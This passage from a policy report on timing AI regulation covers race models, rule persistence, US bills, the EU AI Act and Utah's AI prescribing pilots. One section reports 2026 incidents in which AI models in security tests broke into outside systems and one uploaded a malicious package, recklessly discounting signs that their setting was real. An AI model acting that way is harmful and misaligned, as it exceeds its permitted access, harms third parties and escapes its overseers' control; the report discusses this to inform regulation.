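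Rules can also make a race worse. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who either follow safety procedures or skip them to work faster, and who copy whatever seems to succeed. Suppose two developers who follow the procedures split a prize of 100 and get 50 each. If both skip the procedures and work 1.5 times as fast, they get the prize sooner, so it is worth 75 to each, but each has a probability *p* of losing everything. Together they do better by following the procedures when *p* is above one third, because 50 is then more than 75 × (1 − *p*).

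A developer who cuts corners against a careful rival wins the whole prize, worth 150 because it comes sooner, and the rival gets nothing. Carefulness spreads only if its average payoff against the two kinds of rival is higher than that of cutting corners, so 50 + 0 must exceed (150 + 75) × (1 − *p*), which requires *p* to be above 78%.

Regulation helps when the risk is between 33% and 78%. Above that range developers are careful anyway, and below it a safety rule would make them worse off. Han and colleagues find that the range widens as more developers join the race. When the prize is many years away, developers can be too careful, and looser monitoring can leave them better off.

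These thresholds are much too high to guide policy, because the model includes only the developers' gains and losses. Even an extension that spreads the damage among the developers in the race leaves out harm to everyone else. If the public would bear most of the harm from an accident, a safety rule could be worthwhile at a far lower risk than 33%.

### Do governments lift rules?

The case for delaying a rule is much stronger if governments rarely lift rules. The newsletter post *The negative feedback loop that could "doom" AI* argues that some American laws have stood for decades with little effort to improve them. Its main example is the National Environmental Policy Act, which has required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects since 1970. Congress did not set general deadlines and page limits for these studies until 2023.

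Nuclear power is another common example. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI policy, recounts the argument that heavy early regulation may have deprived the world of a lot of cheap, clean energy. If so, the caution itself did lasting damage, because power companies burned more coal instead.

Hospital entry permits give a rough idea of the odds that a rule will be lifted. Nearly 40 years after Congress repealed its own permit law, only about 15 of the 50 states were without such permits. If a rule in the worked example had a 30% chance of being lifted once the technology proved safe, the thresholds for waiting would be about 49 and 26, which are closer to those for a permanent rule than to those for one the government can lift.

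Other rules and moratoria have lasted for very different lengths of time:

| Rule or moratorium | Began | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's block on ChatGPT | March 2023 | Lifted after about four weeks |
| Scientists' voluntary pause on some gene-splicing experiments | 1974 | Gave way to safety guidelines within two years |
| US pause in funding for experiments that make some viruses more dangerous | 2014 | Lifted in 2017, with a new review process |
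| FCC rule that made telephone companies share lines for broadband | 1999 | Ended in 2003 |
| EU halt on approving new genetically modified crops | 1998 | Ended in 2004, after stricter labelling rules |
| Wisconsin's restrictions on new nuclear plants | 1983 | Repealed in 2016 |
| Federal control of US air fares and routes | 1938 | Congress voted to end it in 1978 |
| US ban on civil supersonic flight over land | 1973 | President Trump ordered its repeal in 2025 |

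These are well-known cases, not a random sample, so they can't show how likely a government is to lift a new AI rule. Most of the short-lived rules were pauses that people expected to end, and researchers or companies were pressing to end them. Airline regulation, by contrast, protected the airlines from new competitors and lasted 40 years.

Long-lasting rules aren't necessarily mistakes. Supersonic aircraft made loud booms over people's homes in 1973 and for decades afterwards. In the worked example, a government should keep its rule if the technology turns out to be dangerous.

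A decision not to regulate can be just as hard to reverse. Congress extended the Internet Tax Freedom Act's temporary ban on new access taxes several times and made it permanent in 2016. The FCC's temporary exemption for online services lasted more than a decade, and Congress has narrowed Section 230 only slightly since 1996. Companies that do well under light rules have the same reason to defend them that hospitals have for defending their permits.

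Narrower rules replaced three of the moratoria in the table. Suppose the government in the worked example also replaced its first rule with a lighter one that cost 1 a year instead of 3. Acting early would then be worth 15.8 instead of 16.7. Waiting would be better for any harm below 39 if a later rule could stop the harm, and for any harm below 21 if it could not.

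## Does the internet's history apply to AI?

Governments face two decisions about regulating AI, which economic models usually treat as one. The first is when to impose rules on the companies that build AI models, for example by requiring safety tests before release. The second is when to loosen existing rules on using AI in fields such as medicine, teaching and law, for example by letting software prescribe drugs. A government could tighten the rules on builders while loosening those on users.

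The evidence on health care and education mostly concerns the rules on users. Nurse practitioners working without a doctor did well with routine check-ups and worse in emergency departments, so a state deciding what software may do in a clinic has good reason to start with routine work. None of those studies involved a product that could harm large numbers of people who never used it, so Congress can't use them to decide whether to require safety tests for AI models. But Congress can learn from hospital permits that the firms a rule protects may defend it for decades.

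The internet's history seems more relevant to the rules on builders, and people on both sides of that argument use it.

### The case for waiting

In testimony to a House subcommittee in May 2025, Thierer asked Congress for a "learning period", a moratorium on state AI rules that interfere with trade between states. He cited as precedents the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 and a 2004 law that shielded the new private space flight industry from regulators. Under his proposal, states could still pass laws that treat every technology alike, and Congress could still write national rules. He warned that without a moratorium, someone starting an AI company in a dorm room would face hundreds of different definitions, reporting duties and liability risks.

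The precedents support him less than he suggests. The 1998 law blocked new taxes, and a state that lost revenue could raise another tax later, but it can't undo an accident that a safety rule would have prevented. The 2004 law kept the Federal Aviation Administration from regulating the safety of space passengers, who accept the danger when they buy a ticket, but the agency could still protect people on the ground. An AI moratorium on that model would let willing users take risks while states kept the rules that protect everyone else. Neither measure ended on schedule. Congress made the tax ban permanent and has extended the space moratorium several times, most recently to 2028.

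Thierer also counted more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025, but few bills become law. In November of that year the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 introduced and 131 enacted, or about one in nine, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Still, 131 new laws in a year is a lot for a company with five employees to follow. CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate is mostly a forecast based on its own assumptions.

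Cruz's SANDBOX Act, which would let companies apply for waivers from federal regulations, mainly targets the rules on users. R Street Institute's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act* argues for it on the grounds that agencies rarely revisit old rules. It cites a 2017 Deloitte survey which found that agencies had never updated 68% of federal regulations and had updated another 17% only once. A rule can go unamended because it still works, so these figures don't show how many rules are obsolete.

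Kraus notes that many transport regulations assume a person is driving, and that lenders must explain why they turned down an application for credit, which is difficult with some AI models. If the lending rule were waived, an applicant rejected by software might never learn why.

Each year the White House science office would send Congress a list of regulations to repeal or amend, and a simple majority in each house could approve the changes. Companies could try a new method under a waiver, and Congress could change the rule permanently if the trial went well. This resembles the learning by doing that some economic models recommend. The process would work only if the office collected evidence of harm as carefully as evidence of savings. The office would not be a neutral judge, because if an agency refused its request for a faster waiver procedure, the office could appeal and then decide the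 appeal itself.

In November 2026 the Cato Institute made a more political argument. Londono (2026) writes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the new Congress wants strict AI rules, but any bill has to survive a veto from an administration that prefers a light touch. He sees an opening for a light federal law that deals with the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so he is probably right about what can pass before 2029, but a law that can pass isn't necessarily the best one.

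### The case for acting sooner

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, argue that the federal government has built up a "regulatory debt" by applying laws written for other industries to technology companies instead of passing new ones. The term is an analogy to "technical debt", which programmers use for shortcuts that save time now but make later changes harder. Search engines, app stores, cloud computing and data brokers grew without rules of their own, and a few companies came to dominate them. AI developers now get their data, computing power and customers through those same markets.

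Their best example is from June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. Congress had passed no law on frontier models (the most capable ones), but the companies that built them still faced regulation, through sudden orders under a law meant for something else. An investor who dislikes unpredictable rules might prefer a statute.

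Demis Hassabis proposed an industry-run regulator like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because a government agency supervises it and Congress wrote the laws it enforces. They want Congress to create an expert agency responsible for safety testing, competition and data protection.

They are right that relying on general law can be slow. The federal government sued Google over its search monopoly in 2020 and won almost four years later. But they don't estimate how large the regulatory debt is. An early search regulator might also have protected Google from newcomers, as the Civil Aeronautics Board protected airlines.

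Dario Amodei's proposal deals more directly with the danger from AI models. In an essay published on 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause, partly because he thinks it would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. But he wants developers to slow down enough to do the work safely. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) summarises the five parts of the law he proposes, which would cover only companies at or near the frontier:

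| Part | What companies would face |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally |
| Testing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block a release or further training |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts working inside the company, as bank supervisors do |
| Speed limit | A waiting period before a much more capable model may help to build the next one |
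| Pacing | No training or release beyond set levels of capability without matching gains in safety |

The speed limit is meant to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models faster than people can check them. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants development to stop, found the 14-day offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models will follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks, and six of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers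 could keep working with older models.

Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to at least January. It moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. In Gan's model, slowing down reduces the danger only if safety research gains enough from the extra time, and these repairs are some evidence that it can. But the number of issues doesn't show how serious they were, or whether the company could have fixed them without the delay.

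Amodei's proposed law would cover his own company, Anthropic, and he acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that critics have accused it of seeking regulatory capture. The charge fits hospital permits better, since those let established hospitals object to newcomers, while Amodei's rules would apply first to Anthropic and its largest rivals. His rules could still make it more expensive for a smaller company to catch up. The heads of several of those large rivals, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, backed his first call for a slowdown in September. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the detailed plan has been received coolly outside Anthropic.

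### How AI differs from the early internet

The early internet had serious accidents too. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself between computers much faster than he had intended. It disabled an estimated 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the network. Engineers stopped it within days, a jury convicted Morris under a 1986 computer crime law, and the Pentagon paid for a centre to coordinate responses to future attacks. No one required programmers to get a licence, and the internet's later growth suggests this was the right decision.

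In the accidents of 2026, by contrast, the AI models themselves entered real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. Researchers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests.

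These incidents happened while the companies were still testing, so a rule that applied only at release would not have prevented them. The incidents support Amodei's idea of assessing a model's risks before a company uses it internally. They are better evidence of weak controls than of a coming catastrophe. The worst harms Amodei warns about, such as bioterrorism and the loss of human control over AI, are still forecasts.

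AI is also changing faster than the internet did. The internet began as four linked computers and took more than 20 years to open to business, and Congress passed its main internet law five years after that. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models took only four years to go from struggling with a single line of code to writing most of the leading AI companies' software. The Straits Times reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

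The speed of AI development weakens the case for a long moratorium. In 2025 the House passed a ban on state AI rules that would have lasted until 2035. But AI's speed is also a reason not to write detailed rules, since they would soon be out of date. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would cover developers that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. As chips get cheaper, that threshold will cover more companies, and it could still miss a dangerous model that needed less computing power. Letting a regulator change the threshold would work better than fixing it in law.

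Thousands of companies sold internet access in the late 1990s, and almost anyone could start a website, so a regulator could never have inspected every site. Only a few companies build frontier models, and a regulator could visit all of them. Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, describes the act's targets as a "handful of companies" in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

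Rules that cover only the largest developers would also spare Thierer's founder in the dorm room, who could not afford to train a frontier model anyway. The founder might still suffer if a regulator blocked a model's release, because many start-ups build on other companies' models. The regulator would also be easier to capture if it oversaw only a few companies.

AI also differs from the early internet in the older rules it faces. Many laws reserve the work of doctors, teachers and lawyers for people, but in 1995 no law reserved the job of a search engine for licensed professionals. Andreessen exaggerates when he says that AI is already illegal for most of the economy, but he is right that these rules limit it. Under a policy of leaving AI alone, companies that build models would therefore face few rules, while a clinic that wanted to replace some of a doctor's work with software would still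 face all the old ones.

Thierer says existing law can deal with the harms of AI. The accidents of 2026 suggest a gap in that argument. American computer crime law generally punishes people who break into a system intentionally, and a company whose model does so by accident may not have had that intent. The victim might be able to sue for negligence, but courts have little experience with such cases. A draft bill now before Congress would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders. Liability is closer to the light-touch approach than a licence is, because it applies only after harm. But it gives a company little extra reason to prevent a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth.

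### Where the law stands in December 2026

The United States still has no federal law on the safety of frontier models. Committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three main proposals as of 4 December:

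| Proposal | Stage | Who would test models | Strongest measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Summary published | Independent organisations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate | Independent organisations | Government approval before any release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding safety standards and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

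Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It is also the only one with formal support from both parties, though only one Republican backs it. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if that happened in January 2027, they would not begin until July 2028. The Commerce Secretary could, however, issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once.

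The bills' supporters have given up on preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. Technology companies had seemed close to winning it until July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year moratorium from a budget bill. A compromise to shorten the moratorium to five years had already collapsed. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and tried to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws his administration found "onerous". In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

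The original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding their own duties on audits, transparency and incident reporting. In November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published a revised version that keeps any state law more protective than the federal one. Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. That would leave Thierer's patchwork of state laws in place, but limit the damage if Congress set the minimum too low.

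States have kept passing laws in the meantime. California and New York require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois will soon require independent audits. In 2025 Thierer quoted Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, worrying about a "patchwork quilt of regulations". A year later Lamont signed a broad AI law despite CCIA's request for a veto.

The Trump administration has also acted without Congress. Its AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect turn the administration's current practice into law. Because officials already influence releases, Congress has to decide whether to limit that power as well as whether to set rules for AI.

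The European Union's AI Act covers both builders and users of AI. It took effect in August 2024 and applies in stages. Bans on a few practices, such as some forms of social scoring, began in February 2025, and duties on the makers of general-purpose models followed that August. Strict rules on using AI in areas such as hiring and exams were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

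Europe acted early, but the Act as passed also required every member state to set up a regulatory sandbox by August 2026. Kraus cites a 2025 survey, paid for by a trade association, in which 59% of small European technology businesses developing AI said regulation had delayed their products, compared with 44% of American ones. The gap fits Cruz's argument, but the survey relies on companies' own assessments of how regulation affected them. The American figure is also high for a country without a federal AI law, so many of the delays probably came from other rules.

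### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is testing what happens when a state gradually loosens its rules on users. Its AI office, which the legislature created in 2024, can adjust how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period. The office must work with the agency that regulates the field, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Cruz's bill could not have done the same, because states decide who may prescribe.

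In October 2026 the state authorised a pilot for Nolla Health, a New York company whose app treats acne. The program lasts one year and covers mild to moderate cases, while people with severe acne go to a doctor, writes Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces, and the app can issue a prescription in 10 to 15 minutes. Prices start at $4.99 a month. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes how the doctors' role shrinks:

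| Patients | What doctors do |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Two doctors approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| Up to the 500th | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week |
| Later patients | A doctor reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral |

The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move on, the app must agree with doctors at least 95% of the time and cause no serious harm, and the state must approve in writing. Nolla therefore has to prove that its product is safe, as it would under a precautionary rule, but it can collect the proof by treating patients.

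If the pilot reaches its last stage, routine reviews will fall from two per prescription to one for every ten prescriptions. This is the kind of saving in skilled labour that Andreessen says regulation prevents. Acne is an easy place to start, though, because the condition is common, the treatments go on the skin, and a patient can stop using a cream.

The safety target is also weaker than it sounds. Even if none of 500 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 170, at the usual 95% confidence level. A problem that affected one patient in 1,000 would probably not appear in the first two stages, but it would harm about 100 people once 100,000 had used the app. Continued sampling would help catch it. Agreement with doctors is also an imperfect measure, because the emergency department study found that doctors vary widely.

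An earlier Utah pilot has been more controversial. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure, for $4 each. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a doctor checks the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and about 10% of later ones receive a safety review.

Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the state's Medical Licensing Board sent a letter in April strongly recommending suspending that pilot. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it. Officials defended the program the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Public Citizen, a consumer group, also objected. It doesn't compete with Doctronic for patients, so it lacks the motive of protecting a profession's income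 that Andreessen might see in the board's letter. Its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) argues that a renewal often depends on whether the patient's condition has changed, a blood test is overdue or a new drug might interact with the old one.

A state can copy this design wherever mistakes appear quickly and affect one patient at a time. Applying it to the companies that build frontier models would be harder. In Nolla's first stage, two doctors stand between the software and the patient. In the security tests that went wrong, nothing stopped the models from reaching other companies' systems, so a regulator would first have to make sure the testing was safe.
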